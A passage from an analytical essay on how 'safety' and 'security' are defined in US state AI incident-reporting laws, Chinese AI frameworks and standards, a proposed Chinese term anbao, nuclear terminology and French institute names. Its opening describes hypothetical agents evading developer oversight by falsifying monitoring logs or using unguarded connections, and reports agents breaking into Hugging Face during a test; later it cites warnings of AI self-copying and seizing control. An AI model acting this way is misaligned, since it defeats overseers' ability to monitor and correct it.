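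California's chapter on whistleblowers has a second, wider definition, under which theft of weights also counts if it results only in damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, but it does not add to what the company must report.

An agent used inside an AI company might get around its developer's controls without injuring anyone. If it did so by deception, such as by writing false entries in the log used to monitor it, and the event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the company must report a "critical safety incident" in all three states. If the agent just found and used an unguarded connection, which isn't deception, the company has no incident to report. The episode might still appear in a quarterly summary, because a large developer's framework must cover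 the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

The clause covers only deception of the developer, so it also excludes an agent that deceives a customer. If a bank's AI agent hid its actions from the bank's staff, the law would not require a report until an injury or a catastrophe occurred.

California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Unless someone suffered physical harm, the duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, whether the test was designed to elicit that deception, and how much the event revealed about catastrophic risk. OpenAI first judges these points itself, and outsiders cannot check its judgement through a records request because the state exempts incident reports from disclosure.

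The laws are thus stricter about deception by a model than about theft of one, since deception must be reported as a warning sign but theft only after it has hurt someone. To that extent, the word "safety" suits the laws well.

### Whether the heading matters

What companies must report depends on the law's definition of a reportable event, not on its title. California's law has "transparency" in its title and New York's has "safety", but both cover the same events. Between 2025 and 2026, New York kept its law's title but changed the list of events, removing theft that causes no injury.

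New York's amended law keeps the word "safety" but changes who receives companies' reports. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that, under the 2025 text, companies would have reported to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The amended law sends the reports to a financial regulator. The choice of agency may matter more than the word. Emergency officials are used to organising a response to a disaster, while financial supervisors are used to examining companies' records, so they may notice different things in the same report.

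California's legislators called the incidents "safety" incidents but kept the reports confidential, because disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That reasoning would fit a security law equally well. The public will get yearly summaries without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The word "safety" has more influence where the text gives officials some discretion. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the amendments, lets the new office consider further reporting requirements if they would "facilitate safety and transparency". An official who understands safety broadly could use this power to ask for reports of stolen model weights before anyone is hurt, while a company that understands it narrowly could object that theft is a security matter. Similarly, Illinois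 auditors need access to experts in "the safety of frontier models", although their job includes checking cybersecurity practices.

Labels also affect who notices a law. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, told its readers that the RAISE Act would require "Security Protocols". eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* calls the events "security incidents" in one paragraph and "safety incidents" in a list soon after. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) classifies the Illinois law as "Cybersecurity regulation" and lists "Safety" as the concern.

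All three states also allow federal rules to replace their own reporting requirements, whatever label the federal rules use. Officials may accept a federal law or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and it is intended to address the same catastrophic risk. A federal rule on "control incidents" could qualify without containing the word "safety". New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept the rule only if it also required independent audits.

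## One word for both in Chinese AI frameworks and standards

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so it would be hard to argue in Chinese that the theft of model weights is a matter of security and not of safety.

In daily use this causes little confusion. Chinese speakers usually join *anquan* to another word, and the compound makes clear which kind they mean.

| Compound | Usual English | What it covers |
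|---|---|---|
| *guojia anquan* (国家安全) | National security | Threats to the state |
| *wangluo anquan* (网络安全) | Cybersecurity | Attacks on networks and computers, and their failure |
| *shuju anquan* (数据安全) | Data security | Theft, leaks and misuse of data |
| *gongneng anquan* (功能安全) | Functional safety | Whether the parts of a machine that should prevent accidents do their job |
| *anquan shengchan* (安全生产) | Production safety | Accidents in mines, factories and other workplaces |
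| *shipin anquan* (食品安全) | Food safety | Food that makes people ill |

The first half of a compound can name what needs protection, as in "data security", or the source of harm, as in "food safety". "AI *anquan*" (人工智能安全) covers both protecting a model from thieves and protecting a patient from the model's wrong advice, two directions of harm that engineers of critical systems distinguish. Some Chinese authors want a separate word for security, *anbao*, but official texts on AI still use *anquan* for both safety and security.

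### How translators choose

Translators of "AI *anquan*" have to choose between "safety" and "security" in English. In 2018 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a white paper on the subject. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), from Stanford University, calls it the "AI Security White Paper". That choice was reasonable, since most of the document is about cyberspace and the state. But CAICT's list of "security" risks also includes algorithms that nobody can explain, biased training data, mass unemployment and physical injury, which English speakers would mostly call safety or social problems. The translators used "safe" instead for CAICT's overall aim, the "safe and steady development of AI".

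In September 2024, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the best-known Chinese document on the subject. TC260 titled its own English version *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), but others still translated the title themselves. *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, has "security" in its headline and "to ensure safety" in its second paragraph. Qiu (2024), in *Governance framework promotes AI security*, wrote "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" where TC260 had written "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent". Liza Mark, a lawyer at an American firm, also chose "security" when writing for her clients in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024).

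TC260 probably chose "safety" with foreign readers in mind. It wrote the framework partly to build consensus among governments, and in 2024 the governments it hoped to reach were holding AI safety summits and founding AI safety institutes.

A single author may use both English words for the same Chinese word. Gui (桂, 2024) has "Safety" in the English title of *Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance and Development Trend Research* and "security" in its English abstract. TC260 used "security requirements" in the English title of its technical document on generative AI services, which sets out how companies should test their models, while translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote "Basic Safety Requirements". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late 2024 survey of Chinese institutions, uses the combined form "safety/security".

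### One principle in two languages

The English version of TC260's framework switches from "safety" to "security" within a few lines. The first principle under the heading "Principles for AI safety governance" is to "commit to a vision of common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" and give "equal emphasis on development and security".

TC260 took this wording from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The Initiative's Chinese text uses *anquan* in both places, and the official English version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, uses "security" in both. The table shows these phrases beside the framework's title and some passages from its second version, from 2025. Those passages appear in both languages in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) by CISS, a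 centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

| Where | Chinese | English | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the framework | 人工智能**安全**治理框架 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Safety |
| Initiative, on relations between countries | 可持续的**安全**观 | A vision of sustainable security | Security |
| Initiative, on priorities | 发展和**安全**并重 | Equal emphasis on development and security | Security |
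| Version 2.0, on loss of control | **安全**、可靠、可控 | Safe, reliable, and controllable | Safe |
| Version 2.0, on filters for models | **安全**护栏 | Safety guardrails | Safety |
| Version 2.0, on weapons | 和平**安全**威胁 | Threats to peace and security | Security |

In these examples the translators wrote "safety" when the subject was an AI system and "security" when it was a country or the world. "Common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" is a set phrase in Chinese diplomacy for relations between states, and "safety" would sound odd there. The meaning also shifts from machines to states in the Chinese text, but the word stays the same.

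"Development and *anquan*" is harder to translate, because both "safety" and "security" make sense. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the two do not conflict, since nobody can accelerate with confidence on a highway if the brakes are not under control. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, translates the pair as "development and safety". "Safety" suits Ding's image better than the Initiative's "security", because brakes prevent accidents.

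The official English does not always follow the pattern in the table. In version 1.0, TC260 warns that hallucinations and wrong decisions in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis can "pose security threats to users' personal safety". An unintended false diagnosis is a safety problem by every engineering test, but here it is called a *security* threat. English readers should therefore be careful about drawing conclusions from a single use of either word. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), by two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains in a footnote that *anquan* has both meanings and says that version 2.0 translates it as "safety" throughout. The passage on weapons in the table is an exception.

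### What the framework covers

TC260 divides the risks in version 1.0 into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. Version 2.0, which TC260 released with China's computer emergency response centre on 15 September 2025, keeps the overall structure and adds detail, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The table groups the risks by kind instead, and its last column shows the main changes that Sheehan and Singer describe.

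| Kind of risk | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in models | Opaque reasoning, bias, hallucinations, poor performance in unfamiliar conditions | More on defects that spread from open-source models to products built on them |
| Attacks on systems and supplies | Stolen parameters, poisoned training data, backdoors, foreign export restrictions | Open-source flaws as a weakness that attackers could exploit in many products |
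| Misuse | Cyberattacks, ordinary crime, help with weapons | Criminals who train "malicious models"; terrorists who obtain weapons knowledge through AI |
| Content the state forbids | Threats to "ideological security"; material that interferes with a country's social system | Still a central concern |
| Social effects | Discrimination, "information cocoons", changed views on employment, fertility and education | Lower demand for labour, weaker independent learning, emotional dependence on AI |
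| Loss of control | The last item under "ethical risks" | A principle of its own, an appendix and emergency measures |

The word even covers export restrictions. In version 1.0, TC260 complains that "certain countries" use technology barriers to disrupt the global supply of chips and software, and it lists this among AI's *inherent safety risks*. An American ban on selling chips to China is therefore an AI safety risk in the official English. By the engineering tests, the ban is neither an accident nor an attack on a system, although a Chinese official could reasonably see it as a threat to the country.

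Loss of control gained the most prominence between the 2024 and 2025 versions. In 2024 TC260 wrote that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. This warning followed a paragraph about AI's effects on the traditional social order, and TC260 proposed no specific remedy. In 2025 it made preventing loss of control a governing principle. It added an appendix under which people would keep the final decision at critical stages, and it proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing Institute of Technology professor who wrote an explanation of the new version, considers the treatment of extreme risks one of its most important changes.

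But version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" for a kind of misuse. In Tsinghua CISS's bilingual extracts, TC260 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger is that terrorists could learn from an AI system how to build such weapons. The loss of control here is over the knowledge, since the system still obeys its user. An English reader searching the document for its stance on rogue AI would find both passages under the same term.

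Version 2.0 also introduces a way to grade risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and on what scale. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for such grading. A hospital chatbot and one that recommends films could then get different grades even if they ran on the same model, as safety engineers would want.

Neither version of the framework is binding. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, guided the project, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei took part in version 2.0. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has not rushed to issue new binding AI laws since its rules on generative AI, and uses TC260's technical work to keep its influence.

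### The standards for generative AI

The standards for generative AI matter more to companies, because a company must register a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration and meet its standards before launching it in China. TC260's technical document, published in February 2024, describes tests for bias, breaches of privacy and forbidden political content. It also encourages companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement by AI systems, but contains no tests for them. In May 2024, TC260 produced the first draft of a more authoritative national standard based on the document. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, this draft left out the long-term risks.

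The regulator released the finished national standards in March 2025, and they took effect that November. According to Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, they require companies to guard against 31 "main *anquan* risks" (主要安全风险), translated as "Main Safety and Security Risks". Violations of "core socialist values" top the list, and these include undermining national unity and endangering national security. Other items match what foreign developers test for.

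A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language its service supports, and update them at least once a month. Colville also looked at a set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement, that a body involved in drafting the standards had helped to write. In those questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research or public art counts as possible "terrorism and extremism". The samples aren't part of the standards, but they suggest how at least one of the drafters understood the categories.

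In October 2025 legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and the amended law took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and *anquan* supervision (安全监管). "Safety supervision" and "security supervision" would both be correct translations. The law's title suggests security, but ethical norms and risk monitoring could equally apply to a model that harms patients by mistake.

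Later that month TC260's secretariat circulated a draft guide to the *anquan* of AI applications, part of a series of guides on cybersecurity. Its drafters came from institutes and data centres for broadcasting, health, education, transport and emergency management, and from two state banks and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. People at a broadcasting institute are likely to worry about content, and those at a health agency about wrong diagnoses. The list of drafters shows how many kinds of official see AI *anquan* as their business, though it gives little indication of what they agreed to require.

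CAICT's 2026 report on AI *anquan* governance draws a firmer line between AI *anquan* and the older fields of cybersecurity and data security, whereas English distinguishes safety from security. CAICT argues that AI risks appear in more varied places, that testing for them is harder and that existing management methods do not fit. In 2018 CAICT had put most technical AI risks under cyberspace security. It now treats AI as a field of its own, still using *anquan* for both safety and security.

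### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks presented a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Its founders described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network".

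The English name reverses the Chinese order by putting safety before development. The Chinese order follows the official phrase "development and *anquan*", and suits a government whose main interest in AI is economic growth. The English order makes it easier to recognise the body as a counterpart to the British and American institutes. "Research network" describes the body better than "association" does, because it connects existing institutions that keep their separate identities, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development, an industrial policy body, is a surprising member that may be there to represent the development side.

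*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the most detailed account of CnAISDA, found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to test models itself. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but their exact relationship with the government was unclear. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were Tsinghua's.

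Some of its members do test models, and they understand *anquan* broadly. Singer and colleagues report that their evaluations range from advice on making dangerous chemicals to outputs that China considers harmful to its national image. CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, covers gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". It also checks for "appeals for rights" by AI systems, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* interprets as a possible sign of concern about loss of control.

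The Chinese body adopted the common English label just as its two best-known counterparts, the British and American institutes, were giving it up.

### Accidents and rogue systems as matters of state

Using one word for both safety and security could make it easier to include accidents and loss of control in security policy. An English-speaking national security official might leave faulty chatbots to safety engineers because "safety" and "security" are separate words, but a Chinese official responsible for *anquan* can't draw that distinction from the word alone.

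There is some evidence that Chinese leaders group these subjects together. On 28 February 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, held a study session at which Xi treated AI as part of national security. According to Concordia AI, the session put AI risks under "public security" (*gonggong anquan*), next to natural disasters, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and cybersecurity. Most of these dangers are unintended, and "public safety", which Concordia AI uses for the same area elsewhere in the newsletter, fits at least as well. That week the government also added AI to its national emergency plan as a risk to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial irregularities.

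Researchers also connect safety and security. In an article on the "bottom line" for AI *anquan*, Weng Chunlu (翁春露, 2025), a doctoral student of national security policy at the Central Party School, models an AI disaster on a "Chernobyl accident". He wants safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and systems with enough redundancy to survive a fault. These are ordinary safety engineering methods, and a state-funded project on national security law paid for the research. In a commentary on version 2.0 reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory describes guarding national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival as a single aim.

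Still, a text about AI *anquan* doesn't necessarily cover every concern the word can include. In December 2024 an official at a leading security think tank published an essay on AI *anquan* and national security. It covers attacks on models, unexplainable algorithms, deepfakes, social disruption and the risk of China falling behind other countries. Concordia AI notes that it does not explicitly address loss of control, which version 1.0 had included three months earlier. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Matt Sheehan's view that the Party has historically used the official formula that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" mainly for national security and sovereign control over AI. In that sense, a chip is "controllable" if no foreign government can cut it off, regardless of how the software on it behaves.

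Having one word for safety and security may make it easier to treat loss of control as a security problem, but British ministers also came to treat it as one, even though English has two words.

The broad word may help more with everyday errors, which fall mostly outside the remit of the British institute and the American state laws. TC260 lists false output, wrong diagnoses and self-driving car failures as *anquan* risks without having to show that they threaten the state. A Chinese regulator who wants rules for hospital chatbots can cite a framework that already covers them.

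### Political control under the name of safety

The same breadth lets censorship appear under the heading of safety, as it did well before chatbots. CAICT's 2018 white paper listed "security applications" of AI, such as monitoring public opinion and helping people censor large amounts of online content. DigiChina's translation uses "security" both for these applications and for injuries from faulty products.

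Colville mainly worries that foreign readers misunderstand *anquan*. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI *anquan* commitments, which the English version calls "AI safety and security" commitments. Scott Singer thought they strongly resembled international thinking about catastrophic risks. Colville replies in his China Media Project article that ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to the generative AI standards. He concludes that they probably understood the phrase as the Party does, with political security first.

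That may go too far. Concordia AI's summary of the commitments mentions dedicated safety teams, adversarial testing, data security and research on the risks of agents, but not socialist values. A company can censor its chatbot because the law requires it and also worry that the chatbot might help someone make a poison. But the commitments are voluntary, and companies must meet the standards to do business, so a company with limited staff has more reason to have them work on the 2,000 questions.

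Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's model named some, but also recommended government initiatives. This small test can't show that the standards caused the answers, but the answers do fit the sample questions, which treat Uyghur cultural preservation as a threat to national unity.

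Chinese readers are less likely to be misled, because the standards openly name "core socialist values". English readers can easily miss the political content when a summary says only that a Chinese model has passed a "safety" test. "Security" would not be much clearer, since they would probably think of hackers. A more useful summary would list what the evaluators tested.

Loss of control and political control are also more closely related for the Party than the two English terms suggest. Sheehan and Singer write that one of the Party's fears is that AI will escape human control, and therefore the Party's control. A switch that stops a rogue agent addresses both concerns. But Sheehan and Singer find that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they do not expect this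 to change soon.

So far the standards reflect those priorities. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan of 24 current and future standards to put its framework into practice. By October some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. The plan also included a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, but when Concordia AI reviewed the plan in early 2025, it was unclear whether anyone had started writing the guide.

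## The proposal for a separate Chinese word for security

In May 2026 Xingyu Zhao (赵), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, asked Chinese engineers to stop using *anquan* (安全) for both safety and security. Zhao proposes that they keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security. *Anbao* is an ordinary Chinese word for the kind of security that guards and police provide.

He opens with the renaming of the British institute from "AI Safety Institute" to "AI Security Institute". The usual Chinese translations of the two names could be identical.

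### What one word does to records

Zhao complains that Chinese engineers have to explain the difference between safety and security each time it comes up, because the vocabulary has no fixed terms for it. He does not claim that they fail to understand it. He draws on *Sorting Things Out*, a 1999 book by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star about how classifications shape organisations. Once a company builds a category into its forms and databases, its staff record what fits the category and tend to overlook what doesn't. If a risk register has a single column for *anquan* problems, for example, nobody can later use it to count how many were accidents and how many were attacks, even if colleagues cleared up the ambiguity in meetings.

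Some research ideas are also hard to express when one word means both "safety" and "security". "Safety-security co-assurance" means that safety and security teams each check a system in their own way and exchange findings at agreed points. "Security-informed safety" means that a safety analysis takes possible attacks into account. The table shows these terms in Chinese and the alternatives Zhao proposes.

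| English | With *anquan* for both | Zhao's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 网络安全 (network *anquan*) | 网络安保 (network *anbao*) |
| AI safety | 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) | 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) |
| AI security | 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) | 人工智能安保 (AI *anbao*) |
| Safety-security co-assurance | 安全-安全协同保证 (*anquan-anquan* co-assurance) | 安全-安保协同保障 (*anquan-anbao* co-assurance) |
| Security-informed safety | 安全知悉的安全 (*anquan*-informed *anquan*) | 安保知情安全 (*anbao*-informed *anquan*) |

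Chinese has settled terms for information security and cybersecurity, but Zhao points out that these do not cover all of security. They leave out areas such as guarding buildings and protecting supply chains. The terms also overlap. For example, three national vehicle standards have "information security" (信息安全) in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in their English ones.

Chinese is more exact than English about misuse. The English version of Zhao's paper lists "misuse" as a cause of both safety and security problems. The Chinese version lists *wuyong* (误用), using something wrongly, as a cause of safety problems and *lanyong* (滥用), abusing it, as a cause of security problems. In English, the "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the ISO/IEC safety guide could include predictable criminal use, but *wuyong* sounds much more like clumsiness.

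### The tampered update

Zhao's main example is a self-driving car. The car's maker can write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim, to show that the car is safe enough for the road. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", facts that would make the argument fail.

The maker's engineers list hazards, such as a pedestrian who steps into the road at night, and add a mitigation for each. Suppose one mitigation is to brake as soon as the software is 50 per cent confident that the object ahead is a person. After testing, the engineers claim that the system has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario they identified, which is true of the software they tested.

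The car also receives software updates over the air. It checks each update's digital signature to confirm that the update came from the maker. An attacker gets around this check and installs an update that changes a threshold in the perception software. If the software now requires 95 per cent confidence before the car brakes, the car may hit a pedestrian in poor light. The safety case still includes the mitigation even though it no longer works in the car.

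The attack is a security failure that defeats a safety argument. To catch it in advance, a reviewer has to ask for a threat model (who might attack the car and how), evidence that the signature check works, and controls on the software supply chain, none of which a list of hazards normally includes. Zhao fears that if the review documents describe everything as "*anquan* problems" (安全问题), the reviewer will ask only whether the list of hazards is complete. The reviewer could still raise the attack as a defeater, but is less likely to think of it.

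This is plausible, but it requires a reviewer who knows hazard analysis but little about attacks, and a maker who reports only what the reviewer asks about. Zhao's survey of standards includes ISO/SAE 21434, under which carmakers manage cybersecurity risks from a vehicle's design to its scrapping. A maker that follows it would have analysed those risks whatever the reviewer asked.

English speakers have also overlooked attacks despite having two words, as in Qi and colleagues' example of medical devices. A separate word can make attacks easier to overlook, because a safety reviewer who sees "security" may leave the matter to another department. With a single word, the reviewer may believe that someone has already dealt with attacks.

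Zhao does not measure how often either mistake happens. He reports no real review in which the word *anquan* led someone to miss a threat, and no count of misread documents. Researchers could easily design an experiment to test the effect of the wording. They could give two groups of Chinese reviewers the same safety case, written with *anquan* throughout for one group and with both words for the other, and count how many people in each group ask for a threat model.

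*Safety Versus Security*, a blog post on the Spanish word *seguridad*, raises a similar concern. Managers might refuse money for security because "Seguridad is already funded" elsewhere, or see the word in someone's job title and assume that this person handles both safety and security. These cases are hypothetical too. The post also cites a researcher who found dozens of differing definitions of the two words in English, so a second word does not guarantee that people agree on what it means.

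### Why *anbao*, and where to write it

Zhao considers several other words for security. *Anfang* (安防) sounds natural in some compounds, but Chinese readers associate it with burglar alarms, cameras and door locks, so it is poorly suited to cryptography or the protection of model weights. *Baomixing* (保密性) means confidentiality, which leaves out integrity and availability. *Anquan fanghu* (安全防护), "safety protection", explains the idea but is too long to build compounds from, and it still contains *anquan*.

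*Anbao* already means protection against threats in diplomacy and public administration. Zhao's example is a joint *anbao* mechanism that the Chinese embassy in Peru set up with the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies. The word also forms compounds easily, such as *anbao* engineering and *anbao* risk. It resembles *anquan* closely enough for readers to guess its meaning, but they can't confuse the two.

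Zhao would leave the names of laws and standards unchanged. Under what he calls a dual-track practice, authors would cite the Cybersecurity Law and national standards by their official titles, with *anquan*, and use *anbao* in their own analysis. At first use they would give both terms, for example "信息安全 (information security; here 信息安保)". They would not use *anquan* alone for security in titles, abstracts and keywords, but journalists and the public could keep saying *wangluo anquan* for cybersecurity. Zhao also invites later authors to cite his paper instead of repeating its argument.

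In a paper that follows his rules, *anquan* means safety except in official names, where it may mean security. A reader who skips the note at first use could think *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity) means the safety of networks. While both words for security are in use, anyone searching for work on cybersecurity would have to search for two terms.

### Zhao's replies to objections

Zhao considers habit the most serious objection. *Anquan* is in the titles of laws, standards, textbooks and professional qualifications, and engineers will not give it up just because a paper proposes a replacement. He replies that they can start with new papers, courses and glossaries, where nothing has to be replaced. He also argues that the word's established use makes change more urgent, because it does harm every day in forms and databases. He says *anbao* will spread if it saves people trouble and disappear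 if it does not.

Others may feel that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term. Zhao agrees that it sounds like public administration, but points out that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" also came from outside computing. He even sees the association as an advantage, since attacks on cars and power stations are no longer a private matter for IT departments.

Another objection is that safety and security are too entangled to be worth separating. Zhao compares them with the causes, symptoms and treatment of a disease, which doctors distinguish because they need to study how one affects another. The tampered update supports his point, because explaining that a security failure defeated a safety argument requires two terms.

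His proposal suits engineering better than the politics he starts from. The "security" in the British institute's new name largely means national security, or *guojia anquan*, an official phrase that his rules would leave unchanged and his glossary does not include. He also does not discuss misaligned systems, so an engineer who adopted both words would still have to decide whether an agent that breaks into a server by itself is a matter of *anquan* or *anbao*.

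No Chinese researcher appears to have published a reply in the months after the paper came out, but one in a Chinese journal or online forum could easily have gone unnoticed abroad.

### Nuclear safety and nuclear security in five languages

Chinese nuclear specialists already write *he anquan* (核安全) for nuclear safety and *he anbao* (核安保) for nuclear security. This is the best precedent for Zhao's proposal, but he does not mention it. Both terms have entries in *国际原子能机构安全术语* (2022), the Chinese translation of a safety glossary by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes standards for the nuclear industry.

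The IAEA defines nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences, to protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risks. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or deliberate unauthorised acts that involve nuclear or other radioactive material, or the places that handle it. Other languages distinguish the two in different ways.

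| Language | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security | How the terms differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 核安全 (*he anquan*) | 核安保 (*he anbao*) | Two words |
| French | *sûreté nucléaire* | *sécurité nucléaire* | Two words |
| Spanish | *seguridad nuclear* or *seguridad tecnológica* | *seguridad física nuclear* | One word with different adjectives |
| Russian | ядерная безопасность (*yadernaya bezopasnost*) | физическая ядерная безопасность (*fizicheskaya yadernaya bezopasnost*) | The adjective "physical" marks security |
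| Japanese | 原子力安全 (*genshiryoku anzen*) | 核セキュリティ (*kaku sekyuriti*) | A word borrowed from English marks security |

The Russian and Chinese terms for security both appear in an IAEA list of publications. The Japanese terms for safety and security appear together in a heading of Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018*, and JNMCC, a Japanese centre for the control of nuclear material, also gives *kaku sekyuriti* as the equivalent of "nuclear security". Japanese writes *anzen* with the same two characters as Chinese *anquan*, so Japan's nuclear specialists faced much the same problem as Zhao and solved it by borrowing the English word "security".

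The drawback of the Spanish and Russian solution is that "physical" suggests fences and guards. That fit the IAEA's first guidance on the subject, issued in 1975, which was about physical protection. But in the introduction to its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) explains that since 2002 it has widened nuclear security to include computer security, among other things. In Russian, a hacker who attacks a reactor remotely is therefore a threat to its "physical" security. Zhao similarly rejects *anfang* because it suggests cameras and locks.

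The Chinese term for nuclear security has also changed. The IAEA's annual report on nuclear security, *2007 年核保安报告* (2007), used *he bao'an* in its title. *Bao'an* (保安) is also the everyday word for a security guard. By 2022 the agency was using *he anbao*, which reverses the last two characters. Its translators had replaced an official term within 15 years despite the force of habit, which supports Zhao's case.

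The IAEA issues its safety standards and its security guidance as two separate series, in several languages, so its translators need two terms to title the books. The Chinese title of the 2022 glossary, *核安全和安保术语*, uses *anquan* for safety and *anbao* for security. Without *anbao*, the title would have to use *anquan* for both. No body has a comparable role in AI, so Zhao has to rely on engineers who choose to follow him.

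Even with such an agency, shared terms take time to establish. The Chinese translation of the 2018 glossary came out in November 2022, a month after a new English edition replaced the original. The IAEA lists that new edition in English, French and Spanish, but not Chinese or Russian. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also agreed on a glossary after several rounds of meetings in Beijing and London (P5, 2022). It has a chapter on "Nuclear Safety and Security" and versions in English, Chinese, French and Russian.

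### Where the nuclear line is unclear

The IAEA's Chinese glossary notes under its entry for nuclear security that there is no strict distinction between the general terms *anquan* and *anbao*. Security concerns malicious acts, while safety concerns the harm that radiation does to people or the environment, whatever the cause. An attack that releases radiation therefore falls under both.

The IAEA divides the response to such an attack by task. For example, a thief might steal a radioactive source from a hospital and abandon it in a scrapyard, where it injures the workers. Guarding the hospital and recovering the source are security tasks, while dealing with the effects of the radiation is a safety task. Under the same rule, the signature check in Zhao's car would be a matter of *anbao* and the protection of the pedestrian a matter of *anquan*.

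Many measures serve both safety and security, such as control over who enters a plant, the design of the building and plans for emergencies. *Anbao* covers protection against malicious acts, but not everything that English speakers call security. In the same note, the agency still uses *anquan* for energy, food and water security.

In the preface to the 2018 edition of its glossary, the IAEA said it had left out terms related to nuclear security because it had not yet revised and harmonised them, although "nuclear security" itself still has an entry. It called the 2022 edition "interim", partly because people still used several security terms in different ways. The IAEA also warns that phrases such as "nuclear safety" and "nuclear security" are open to misunderstanding and mistranslation, because "nuclear" does not logically describe the noun that follows. A newcomer might take "nuclear security"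 to mean protection by nuclear weapons.

The agency has an Office of Safety and Security Coordination to manage the overlap. Its director, Gustavo Caruso, said that the two disciplines can "mutually complement or counteract one another", according to World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*. For example, a locked door that keeps intruders out may also slow staff escaping a fire. Laercio Vinhas, who chaired the agency's advisory committee on nuclear security, said that member states share the goal of managing such conflicts but pursue it in different ways.

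## Institute names and legal texts in French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Korean

French nuclear specialists write *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security, but the French government did not carry this distinction over to AI. In early 2025 it opened the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). In everyday French, *sécurité* covers both ideas, as in *sécurité routière* (road safety) and *sécurité nationale* (national security).

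### France

*Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government dossier from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, presents INESIA as a way to create trust in AI and as "une première en Europe". The second claim holds only if Europe means the European Union, since the British institute was more than a year older.

French public bodies that described INESIA in English mostly took *sécurité* to mean security. On 10 February 2025, four days before Peter Kyle renamed the British institute, LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory, called INESIA the "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security" and said its purpose was to ensure national security in AI and foster public trust. Campus France, the agency that promotes French universities abroad, used the verb "secure" in the title of *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure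 AIs* (2025).

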